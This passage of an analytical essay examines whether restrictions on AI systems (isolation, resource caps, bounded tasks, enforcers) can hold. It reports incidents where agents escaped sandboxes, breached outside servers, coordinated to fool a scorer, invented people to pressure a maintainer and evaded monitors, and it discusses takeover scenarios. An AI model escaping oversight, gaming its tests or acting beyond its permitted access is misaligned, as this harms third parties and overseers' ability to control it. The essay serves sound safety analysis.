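There is a middle ground between the two, because people can check some answers without trusting the AI. Suppose they ask for the prime factors of a large number, listed in order of size. The factors may be very hard to find, but a simple program can multiply them and test whether each is prime. Only one answer is correct, so if the program discards everything else before anyone reads it, the AI can send only that answer or nothing, and has almost no opportunity to add a message of its own.

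Most useful requests leave the AI more choice. For example, a bridge has many acceptable designs, and the AI would decide which ones the engineers see. People who ask for advice on running a company may have no way to check it except by following it.

| What people take from the AI | What they gain | How the AI can affect the world |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Through unintended channels only |
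| Answers that a program can check | Solutions to some problems in mathematics and computing | Through the uses people find for correct answers |
| Designs that experts review | Bridges, medicines, software | Through anything the experts miss |
| Advice that people follow | Help with almost any decision | Through whatever it recommends |
| Actions that the AI takes itself | Work that doesn't wait for people | Directly |

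A thought experiment that begins with a sealed AI also leaves out the time people have to spend using it before they can seal it off. Another commenter pointed out that programs never work the first time, so programmers would spend a long time testing an unfinished AI, much of it without supervision. Even if they isolated the AI on the day they finished it, they would have been working with an almost identical one without isolation the day before.

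AI companies faced the same trade-off in 2026, after their models broke into outside systems during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI removed some of the connections through which its models might reach the internet. It kept others that it needed to run and supervise its work, which were for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who is using a system). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents search for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of these services.

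The isolation still had some value despite these weaknesses. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. The company fixed the problems the agents had found. However, Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

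In a talk covered in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan argued that the isolation that failed at OpenAI in July was a software setting, "internet off", on a shared cloud computer, rather than a physical barrier. Such a setting works only if other software applies it correctly, while a missing cable works whatever the software does. An author who writes that an AI "has no internet access" could mean either kind of isolation, and a critic needs a different argument against each.

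Vaughan proposes using separate networks to isolate the systems an AI might damage, such as power grids, water systems, air traffic control and weapons command. Any data that had to leave these networks would pass through a data diode, a device that physically limits the flow of information to one direction. Vaughan notes that the US nuclear regulator already requires either a diode or a complete gap between a reactor's safety systems and outside communications.

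This arrangement suits a thought experiment in which the AI must be unable to control a particular thing, such as the power grid. The AI can otherwise be as useful and well connected as the author likes. Vaughan adds a second rule that nobody may install AI inside the isolated network, because a gap doesn't protect against a system that the owners bring in themselves.

### When operators remove the restriction

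According to the objection to restricted cases, the agent will go after the missing ability X. But the agent may also gain X without trying, because its operators want it to have X. The objection's premises then apply to the operators, who can see that their goals would be better served if the agent had X and can easily provide it because they control the restriction. The only remaining question is whether the disadvantages to them of removing the restriction would outweigh the benefits.

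In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen expects agent AIs, which take actions themselves, to outcompete tool AIs, which only supply information for people to act on. Branwen argues that agents get more done because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and that they learn better because they can choose what to try and which data to collect. A company that only allowed its AI to give advice would then lose business to companies that allowed theirs to act.

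One of the LessWrong commenters made a similar point about secure computers. In theory, a project could build its own simple hardware and operating system for an AI. But the commenter thought this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years, leaving the project far behind less cautious competitors.

Suppose that connecting an isolated AI to the internet would be worth $1 million a week to a company, and that a serious incident would cost it $200 million. The company benefits from isolation only if the connection would create more than a 0.5% chance of an incident each week. After a bad incident, it might estimate the chance at 2% and disconnect the AI. After a quiet year, it might lower the estimate to 0.2% and reconnect it. But the AI was offline during that year, so the lack of incidents is poor evidence of what it would do online. An operator can therefore come to believe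 that isolation is unnecessary because it has worked well, and an AI that wanted the connection might only have to wait for this to happen.

Anthropic's decision in October 2026 counts against the simplest version of this argument, in which companies drop any restriction that slows them down. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had acted on outside websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Previously, it had done this only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. Search Engine Journal reports that the company moved some public tests offline and dropped others. Developers use public web-search tests to compare their models with rivals', and these tests normally run on the live internet, so the decision put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

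However, Anthropic intends to keep the cutoff only until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this kind of behaviour. In tests, the new measures blocked every case the company had found. It announced no change to web access in the products it sells. A thought experiment based on this decision would have an AI that is offline in the laboratory for some months while customers use related models online.

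Monitoring appeals to operators because it lets them restore a connection without giving up all control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If a thought experiment replaces isolation with a monitor like this, the AI may escape through the connection whenever the monitor misses an attempt.

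Critics say that internet cutoffs hamper development. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that separating data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler doubted that the safety benefits would justify this burden for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training requires many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments.

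OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. A significant number of these were still paused in August. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

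Yet OpenAI went further in October, announcing that it would train its most advanced models with no internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. OpenAI had built an "offline world" of stored web pages where its models could learn to browse and use applications. Because the models can learn these skills offline, the company has less reason to end the isolation. It still plans to do so when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't explained how much better they would have to be.

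Adler's doubt was about a company acting alone, which OpenAI did not do. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks earlier. If every competitor accepts the same restriction, keeping it puts none of them at a disadvantage. The argument from competition is therefore strongest in a thought experiment with many rival companies and no agreement between them.

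Operators also remove isolation for reasons that have little to do with competition. In July 2026, an attack hit more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota. Computertrends reports that the attackers needed no AI, because the systems' controllers were online through mobile modems that still had their default passwords. Someone had connected the controllers without any prompting from an AI.

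### Caps on what an agent has and on what it can get

A resource cap is a fixed limit on the computing power, money, energy or time an agent may use. Authors often state only how much the agent starts with, and that amount is a lasting limit only if the agent can't earn, borrow or receive more.

Suppose an AI gets $1,000 and pays $10 a day for the computer it runs on. Without income, it must stop after 100 days. But after 50 days, with $500 left, it starts earning $12 a day by selling translations. It now gains $2 a day, so it has $1,000 again after another 250 days. If it can also spend all its money each day on renting more computers, and each one earns $12 a day, its money grows by 20% a day and $500 becomes more than $1 million in 42 days. In practice, it would run out of customers well before then, but long after the original allowance had stopped limiting it.

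The operators could respond by taking away everything above $1,000 each night. The AI would then start every day with $1,000, spend it on computing power and earn $1,200, of which the operators would take $200. In 100 days, it would spend $100,000, so limiting how much an agent holds at any one time doesn't limit the total it uses.

Operators could limit the AI's total spending to $1,000, however much it earned. Selling things would then no longer get it more computing power, unless customers gave it time on their own computers in exchange. To prevent that, the operators would have to count all the computing power the AI used, whoever paid for it. Even then, the AI could ask someone else to do a calculation and send it the result.

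| What the operators limit | How the agent could still get more |
|---|---|
| The starting allowance | Sales, loans and gifts |
| The money it holds at any time | Spending its income as it arrives |
| Its total spending | Payment in computing time |
| All the computing power it uses | Results that other people or machines calculate |

Each row requires the operators to observe more of the AI's dealings with the world. They could avoid this work by isolating the AI, since it can't have customers if it can't communicate, but they would then lose most of its usefulness.

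Some caps are easier to enforce because they depend on equipment. A circuit breaker can cut off a computer that draws more than a kilowatt, and the AI can't raise this limit by earning money unless somebody rewires the room. But if the AI finds a method that needs a tenth as many operations, it can do ten times as much work on the same kilowatt, so an author can't assume that a fixed supply of power keeps the AI's ability fixed.

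A deadline limits the total work an agent can do only if something also limits the number of machines it can use. Nobody can lend the agent extra time, as they could lend it money, but it can do more in the same time with more machines. A thousand computers running for an hour can do as much computing as one running for about six weeks.

### Drexler's bounded tasks

An agent may have no reason to seek more resources if its task is small enough. Eric Drexler, whose earlier ideas about confinement Vinge rejected, developed this possibility at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people can get the benefits of very advanced AI from systems that provide services, without building a single agent that pursues its own goals across the world. Translation is his example of a service that could be safe even at a superintelligent level.

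In Drexler's model, systems with bounded goals can together provide a full range of services, including the development of new ones. Developers can also limit what each system can do by restricting the resources and information it receives. Optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so even improving a translation system needn't involve an agent with unlimited aims.

Suppose an AI has to translate a document within an hour, and the work takes 50 minutes on its own computer. If it spent 5 minutes renting a second computer, it could finish in half an hour. But its goal is only to finish on time, so it gains nothing from the second computer. The restriction therefore holds without anyone guarding the AI, because premise 1 of the objection is false in this case.

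The same goal gives a different result if the document is longer. If the work takes 90 minutes on one computer and 50 minutes on two, the AI will miss the deadline unless it rents a second computer. Drexler's approach therefore works best when the operators give the AI enough resources for its task. A thought experiment that combines a bounded task with a severe shortage gives the AI a reason to seek more resources.

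Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a reason an AI might acquire more resources even when it already has enough for its task. An AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted them correctly. If it is trying to maximize its probability of success, it may keep acquiring resources to check the count. The translator, likewise, could use its spare ten minutes to rent a thousand computers and search for mistakes. The deadline would end the search, but it wouldn't prevent the AI from renting the computers. To prevent that, the designers would have to make the AI stop when the translation is good enough, or penalize it for using extra resources.

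Many bounded tasks can also add up to an unbounded one. If a manager gives an AI a new task every hour, each with a budget of $10, the AI can spend up to $87,600 in a year. Each task could build on the results of the last, and together they could amount to running a company. Drexler's limits apply to each task separately, so any limit on the combined work depends on the manager.

Branwen's argument gives people a reason to remove that manager, who is slow. Drexler argues instead that competition provides little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems and that human oversight adds value to the work. The products of 2026 don't settle the dispute. Engadget mentions Dots, OpenAI's agents that browse the web and use apps for people. Drexler's model allows for agents as one kind of product, and an agent that books a flight has a bounded task, unlike one told to increase a company's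 profits for as long as it can. Drexler also accepts that advanced AI services could make it easier for someone to develop dangerous agents, so he doesn't assume that everybody will keep to bounded tasks.

### Putting the enforcer in the story

An enforced restriction is only as stable as its enforcer, so an author who relies on one has to say who enforces it and why they continue. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of deciding to reconnect an isolated AI. The isolation then has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. A conclusion about the distant future therefore depends heavily on the company, even if the AI never tries to get out.

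Requiring a second party's consent to lift the restriction can make it last much longer. If an independent regulator must also agree, and each party has a 5% chance of agreeing in any year, both will agree in only one year in 400 on average. The isolation then has an 88% chance of lasting fifty years. But this assumes that their decisions are unrelated, and a war or a rival country's progress might persuade both at the same time.

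A regulator does most to maintain isolation when its interests differ from the company's. A company that runs an AI gains from every useful connection and loses from every delay. A nuclear regulator earns nothing when a power station connects its safety systems to the internet, so it has less reason to allow the connection.

A thought experiment can include these details instead of just stating that the AI has no internet connection. For example, the AI runs in a building with no outside cables, the company running it loses its licence if it installs one, and an independent inspector visits every week. A critic who expects the AI to get online then has to explain why the company would take that risk, or how the inspector would miss the cable.

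## What have AI systems done when something was withheld from them?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that should have kept them offline. OpenAI had enforced this restriction with barriers meant to isolate its models, but the models got past them. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected, so that restriction was described but not enforced.

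Both companies were testing whether models could break into a target and retrieve a piece of secret text called the flag. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model describes an early case from 2024 in which the target failed to start. The model used access that the testers had left open by mistake to start a new copy of the target, which gave it the flag.

### OpenAI's barriers

OpenAI's ExploitGym test gives each AI agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks the agent to use it to get the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that gave them no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. The sandboxes weren't completely sealed, because the agents needed to install software.

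The agents obtained both things OpenAI had withheld, through flaws nobody had known about. They then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. By July 19, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

In its first statement about the case, OpenAI (2026) said that the models wanted solutions to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had worked out their flags by other means, but believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for it. These agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.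 OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

Premise 1 of the objection, that the missing ability would serve the agent's goal, was therefore true of the internet connection, which helped agents work out their flags, but false of the data at Hugging Face. The agents went after both because an agent acts on what it believes would help. So an author can't assume that an AI won't pursue an ability that would be useless to it.

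The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. These agents, like the translator who couldn't meet the deadline with one computer, had a reason to look for more than they had been given.

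The agents took many steps to get from a sandbox to Hugging Face's servers. In May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, which deleted the agents' messages. By July 8, a new set of agents had regained internet access and set up another message board. They found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and were running commands on its servers a day later. billjackson7's hypothesis of recursive privilege escalation predicts this pattern, though one case can't show that such a path generally exists.

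Thought experiments usually feature a single AI, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it. Only one or two are likely to get out if the agents can't communicate, but if they can, the first to succeed can tell the rest.

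OpenAI, which was enforcing the restrictions, also made mistakes. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know what this meant. OpenAI also hadn't switched on its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that the current version of those systems would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A defender of restricted cases can fairly say that the barrier failed partly because nobody was monitoring it.

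OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case, of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI used a sandbox to block the model's access to outside websites and told it to post its results only to an internal chat. Because the instructions for its benchmark called for public submission, the model spent an hour finding a gap in the sandbox and submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A sandbox may therefore have held for years because the models in it didn't try for long to get out.

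### Anthropic's description

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January, and published a much longer analysis. In every case, the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in an outside partner's set-up left them online. OpenAI reports that the same partner's tests also gave its models internet access by mistake, after the models had been told they had none.

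Anthropic's models didn't have to get past any barrier to reach the internet, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether an agent can get past one. They do show what the models tried to do once they had access.

| Model | Why it went beyond the exercise | What it obtained | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through malicious software in a public library | Access to a security company's live database | The session timed out |
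| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | User records and credentials | It lost access |
| An internal research model | Its target had shut down | Files from an outside company | It decided that the company was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It had made its own target unreachable by accident | Administrator access and one person's private information | It used up its budget |

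In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. The description "no internet access" had given the model an excuse to misread what it saw, without limiting what it could do.

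Anthropic then replayed part of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in 88% of replays with this evidence, up from about 11% without it, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that a system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software there, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

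Opus 4.7 usually identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. Adding a record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of replays. Putting a banner on the company's system that prohibited access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. The rate fell to zero when the operators themselves said that access was prohibited.

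Anthropic had falsely told the models that they couldn't do certain things, but had never forbidden those things. Giving a rule worked much better than describing limits, at least while the rule was recent. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. A thought experiment in which the AI "has been told to stay offline" should therefore specify how often someone repeats the instruction.

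### The model that stopped

The internal research model had been attacking a company for some time when it recognised the company's name, decided the company was outside the exercise, and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign because the model was its most recent.

Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment many times, letting the model take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the target company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. So the model would stop if it concluded that the target was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion by itself.

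A 5.5% chance of stopping may still add up over a long run. If the model had a new chance of that size every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if the same reasoning led it to continue past every warning sign, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

A simpler change had a larger effect. When Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, the model quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its run, but an error in the test software prevented it.

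### Internet allowed, approval withheld

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access when it tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, and they already had the internet access that OpenAI's agents had gone to great lengths to get.

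In the most serious run, the agent could not add code to a public software project without approval from a human maintainer, who reviewed every change. The agent tried to add malicious code as a way to complete the challenge. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

One careful person enforced the restriction here, and it held even though the agent tried hard to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can get people to do things for it, and this agent tried to. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, and an agent that can approach thousands of projects needs only one careless reviewer to succeed.

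### Missing tools, skills and money

Researchers have also studied whether agents can make up for missing tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent that could only run commands and edit files, and had it repeatedly rewrite its own program while its language model stayed the same. The share of problems it solved on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%, partly because it wrote itself better editing tools.

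In *SkillWeaver* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had agents explore websites, practise tasks there and save what worked as small programs. This raised the agents' success rate on a standard set of web tasks by a relative 32%. Weaker agents gained up to 54% when given programs written by stronger agents. An author who removes a skill from an AI in a thought experiment should therefore say whether the AI can get that skill from another AI.

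In both experiments, the researchers asked for the improvement and kept what worked. The results support premise 3, that there is a path to the missing ability, but not the claim that an agent would take it unasked. The July agents provide some evidence for that claim. Within four days, without being asked, they had built a file-sharing system, personal mailboxes, automatic logs of computer restarts, and a way of signing messages after some agents began to impersonate others. But they were also very clumsy at times, blocking one another's work, ignoring requests to pause and confidently predicting restarts that didn't happen.

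The most direct published test of whether AI systems can obtain resources is *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI. It uses 20 groups of tasks to test the abilities a model would need to copy itself and survive independently, and some of these tasks involve obtaining money or computing power. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts meets it. The models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks.

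Mythos 5, a far more capable model, met the same kind of obstacle in 2026. To publish its software, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It then found a free email service that didn't require one and published its software without the money, much as the AI with only email could have a virus made without getting its own laboratory.

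### How often do models accept a restriction?

Models also stay within many restrictions. Anthropic built two simulated tests to measure how often they do. In one, the model had an ordinary programming job that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The other was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. In this exercise, Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

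| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Did something severely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

The newest models are generally better at staying in the sandbox, so a more capable AI is not always more likely to try to get out. But a model that stays within one restriction may still break another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

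It is hard to estimate real-world rates from these percentages. The test program was designed to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. The models also did severe harm only when they thought, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. A model might behave better if it were sure that the people were real, or it might persuade itself that they weren't, as Mythos 5 did in the actual incident.

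Some of the July agents refused too. A few read the message board, decided that the others were doing something unethical and left. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. But such refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, often after noting that the attack was outside their task.

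The same models behave differently under ordinary conditions. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An author who bases an imaginary AI on the July agents should therefore say which of those conditions the AI is under.

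### Why did they do it?

One explanation is that training had rewarded workarounds. OpenAI found that elaborate forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of tools, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack. Anthropic ran something closer to a controlled comparison, using a simplified simulation of that attack. None of the eight released models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

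Training can also teach a model to accept that it can't complete a task. Anthropic developed training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind reduced the model's tendency to reason its way around evidence and rules from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. Still, Anthropic found no single root cause for what Mythos 5 did, and this tendency hadn't grown during its training.

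Another explanation is that the models pursued their tasks too narrowly. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model was pursuing any goal other than completing the exercise, and none of the models tried to hide what they had done. The model that quit as soon as it was free to do so fits this explanation well. Hopeless tasks made the behaviour more likely, but some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

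The July attack looks more like the general pursuit of power that instrumental convergence predicts. Hundreds of agents with different tasks began seeking the same things, including credentials, internet access and control of servers. Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The systems classified 66 of them as showing a broad interest in getting infrastructure or credentials that the group could share, though the researchers had no time to check the classifications closely.

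But those agents' goals were less varied than their tasks. They all aimed to pass the same test, and 97 of the 100 aimed to get access to its scorer or information about it. One of the leading agents seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no link to the test there. Some agents even ended their own runs so that the others could learn from the result, although Bostrom lists self-preservation as a convergent goal. Many of those agents had concluded that they had already failed, so they had little to lose by stopping.

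The evidence best fits agents that wanted to pass a test and had learned in training to keep trying. It can be explained without a desire for power for its own sake. This should do little to reassure an author whose thought experiment relies on a restriction, because wanting to pass a test was enough to lead agents to break one.

### What the number of incidents can't show

Anthropic's July review found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had broken into an outside system. That rate, about one in 23,500, is not strong evidence that models nearly always stay where they should. Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, but nobody has reported how many contained a way out that worked, or in how many the model had any reason to look for one. If only 60 runs met both conditions, models took the opportunity in one in ten of them.

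It is also unclear how to count these cases. The July attack was one incident, or about 700 if each participating agent counts separately. But those agents read one another's messages and copied one another's plans, so they were far from independent trials. Similarly, four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company.

Some incidents may have gone undetected or undisclosed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident, though a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no agents hacking outsiders. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language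 wiki and other sites, which OpenAI didn't disclose until Reuters reported it. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, quotes Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, who pointed out that Anthropic found its first cases because it had started looking.

Monitoring doesn't always work, either. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it also accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

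## What can a restricted case show if the restriction would not last?

AIs have got round some restrictions and people have lifted others, so a critic who predicts that a restriction will fail may well be right. Whether this damages the thought experiment depends on what the author concludes from it. The philosopher John Norton argues that thought experiments are "merely picturesque arguments", and that what we learn from them comes from their premises. If so, the critic has to show that the argument needs the restriction to last. For example, Schrödinger gave his imaginary cat no food, so a real cat in its place would eventually starve, but this doesn't matter because his experiment takes only an hour.

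Authors use restricted cases for four purposes. They may argue that an AI would be dangerous even without some ability X, or that it would be safe because it lacks X. They may compare an AI with X to the same AI without it, to see how much X contributes to the danger. Or they may imagine an extremely secure box to find out the most that containment could achieve. The argument that an AI is safe depends most on the restriction lasting, but the other three uses can also fail, each in a different way.

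### Restrictions as idealizations

Scientists often describe systems that couldn't exist. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. Rohwer and Rice's *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) explains Weisberg's three kinds with examples.

In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem so that they can solve it, and put the complications back later. Galileo wanted to know how objects fall when nothing slows them down. He couldn't remove all resistance, so he studied a system with as little as possible and assumed it was close enough. In minimalist idealization, scientists leave something out for good because it makes no difference. Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, ignores collisions between molecules, and including them wouldn't change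 its predictions at low pressure. In multiple-models idealization, scientists use several models that contradict one another. The US National Weather Service uses three flawed models because that gives it the most accurate forecasts.

Depending on the question, an author who stipulates that an AI never gains some capability may be leaving out something irrelevant, like the collisions between molecules in explanations of Boyle's law, or postponing a complication that matters. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017), a discussion of Kathleen Wilkes's criticisms, gives the example of a person who travels at the speed of light. A physicist might use this example to learn something about particles, but it could not show what human beings need to survive.

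In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) discuss how scientists check their idealizations. They quote the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealizations. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity, although its electrons can move at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. When Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, he got more precise energy levels, and Bohr's results turned out not to depend on ignoring it. Sommerfeld still treated the proton as having no internal structure. Luo and Chua argue that a partial check like this gives a model some justification, even without a complete description of the world.

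Authors can check a restriction in the same way, by weakening it a little. For example, a paper might claim that an AI with no network connection will do no harm outside its building. We could weaken the restriction by assuming a 0.1% chance each month that the AI gets a connection. The chance that it gets one is then about 1% in a year and 11% in ten years, so the original claim is a good approximation for a year but not for a decade. If the monthly chance is 5%, the chance of a connection within a year is 46%, and the claim isn't a good approximation even for that long.

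### Dangerous even without the missing ability

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky answers readers who think only a superintelligence could overpower humanity. He assumes each AI can do roughly what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. The AIs have no bodies and none of the cognitive superpowers Bostrom describes. But Karnofsky also asks readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity.

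The danger comes from their numbers. Developing an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and increase their number to billions. The calculation assumes that this AI arrives around 2036. An earlier date would mean fewer copies, but even a tenth as many would outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one.

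The AIs in Karnofsky's story might plausibly not stay at a human level. As hundreds of millions of skilled researchers, they might soon design something much more intelligent, and Karnofsky himself expects them to do massive amounts of research on using computers more efficiently. But this doesn't help anyone who rejects his conclusion, because if AIs of human ability could defeat humanity, they presumably could also do so after becoming superintelligent. It also doesn't matter if the AIs get bodies, since acquiring physical means is already part of how they win in the story, where they recruit human allies and operate robots remotely.

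This defence covers only assumptions that make the author's conclusion harder to reach. Karnofsky also assumes the AIs are hostile and coordinate with one another, which makes his conclusion easier to reach. A critic who thinks the AIs would have different aims and get in one another's way has a relevant objection, and Karnofsky can't answer it by saying that reality would be worse. He leaves the question of motives for later and concludes only that an attack could succeed if it happened.

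The defence also assumes that more ability never reduces the danger. This is usually true for a single agent with a fixed goal, because the agent can leave X unused and act as before. It can be false if X removes the agent's reason for doing harm. In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, for example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had tasks they couldn't solve properly, and better hacking skills might have let them finish without attacking anyone.

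Suppose an AI finds 30% of its tasks impossible, tries to break into another computer in 10% of those, and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, so that it breaks in during 0.6% of all its tasks. A more skilled version finds only 5% of its tasks impossible, tries to break in at the same rate, and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. It breaks in during 0.3% of all its tasks, half as often as the first version, even though its attempts succeed three times as often. Karnofsky's argument avoids this problem because his AIs want to overthrow humanity regardless of what else they can do.

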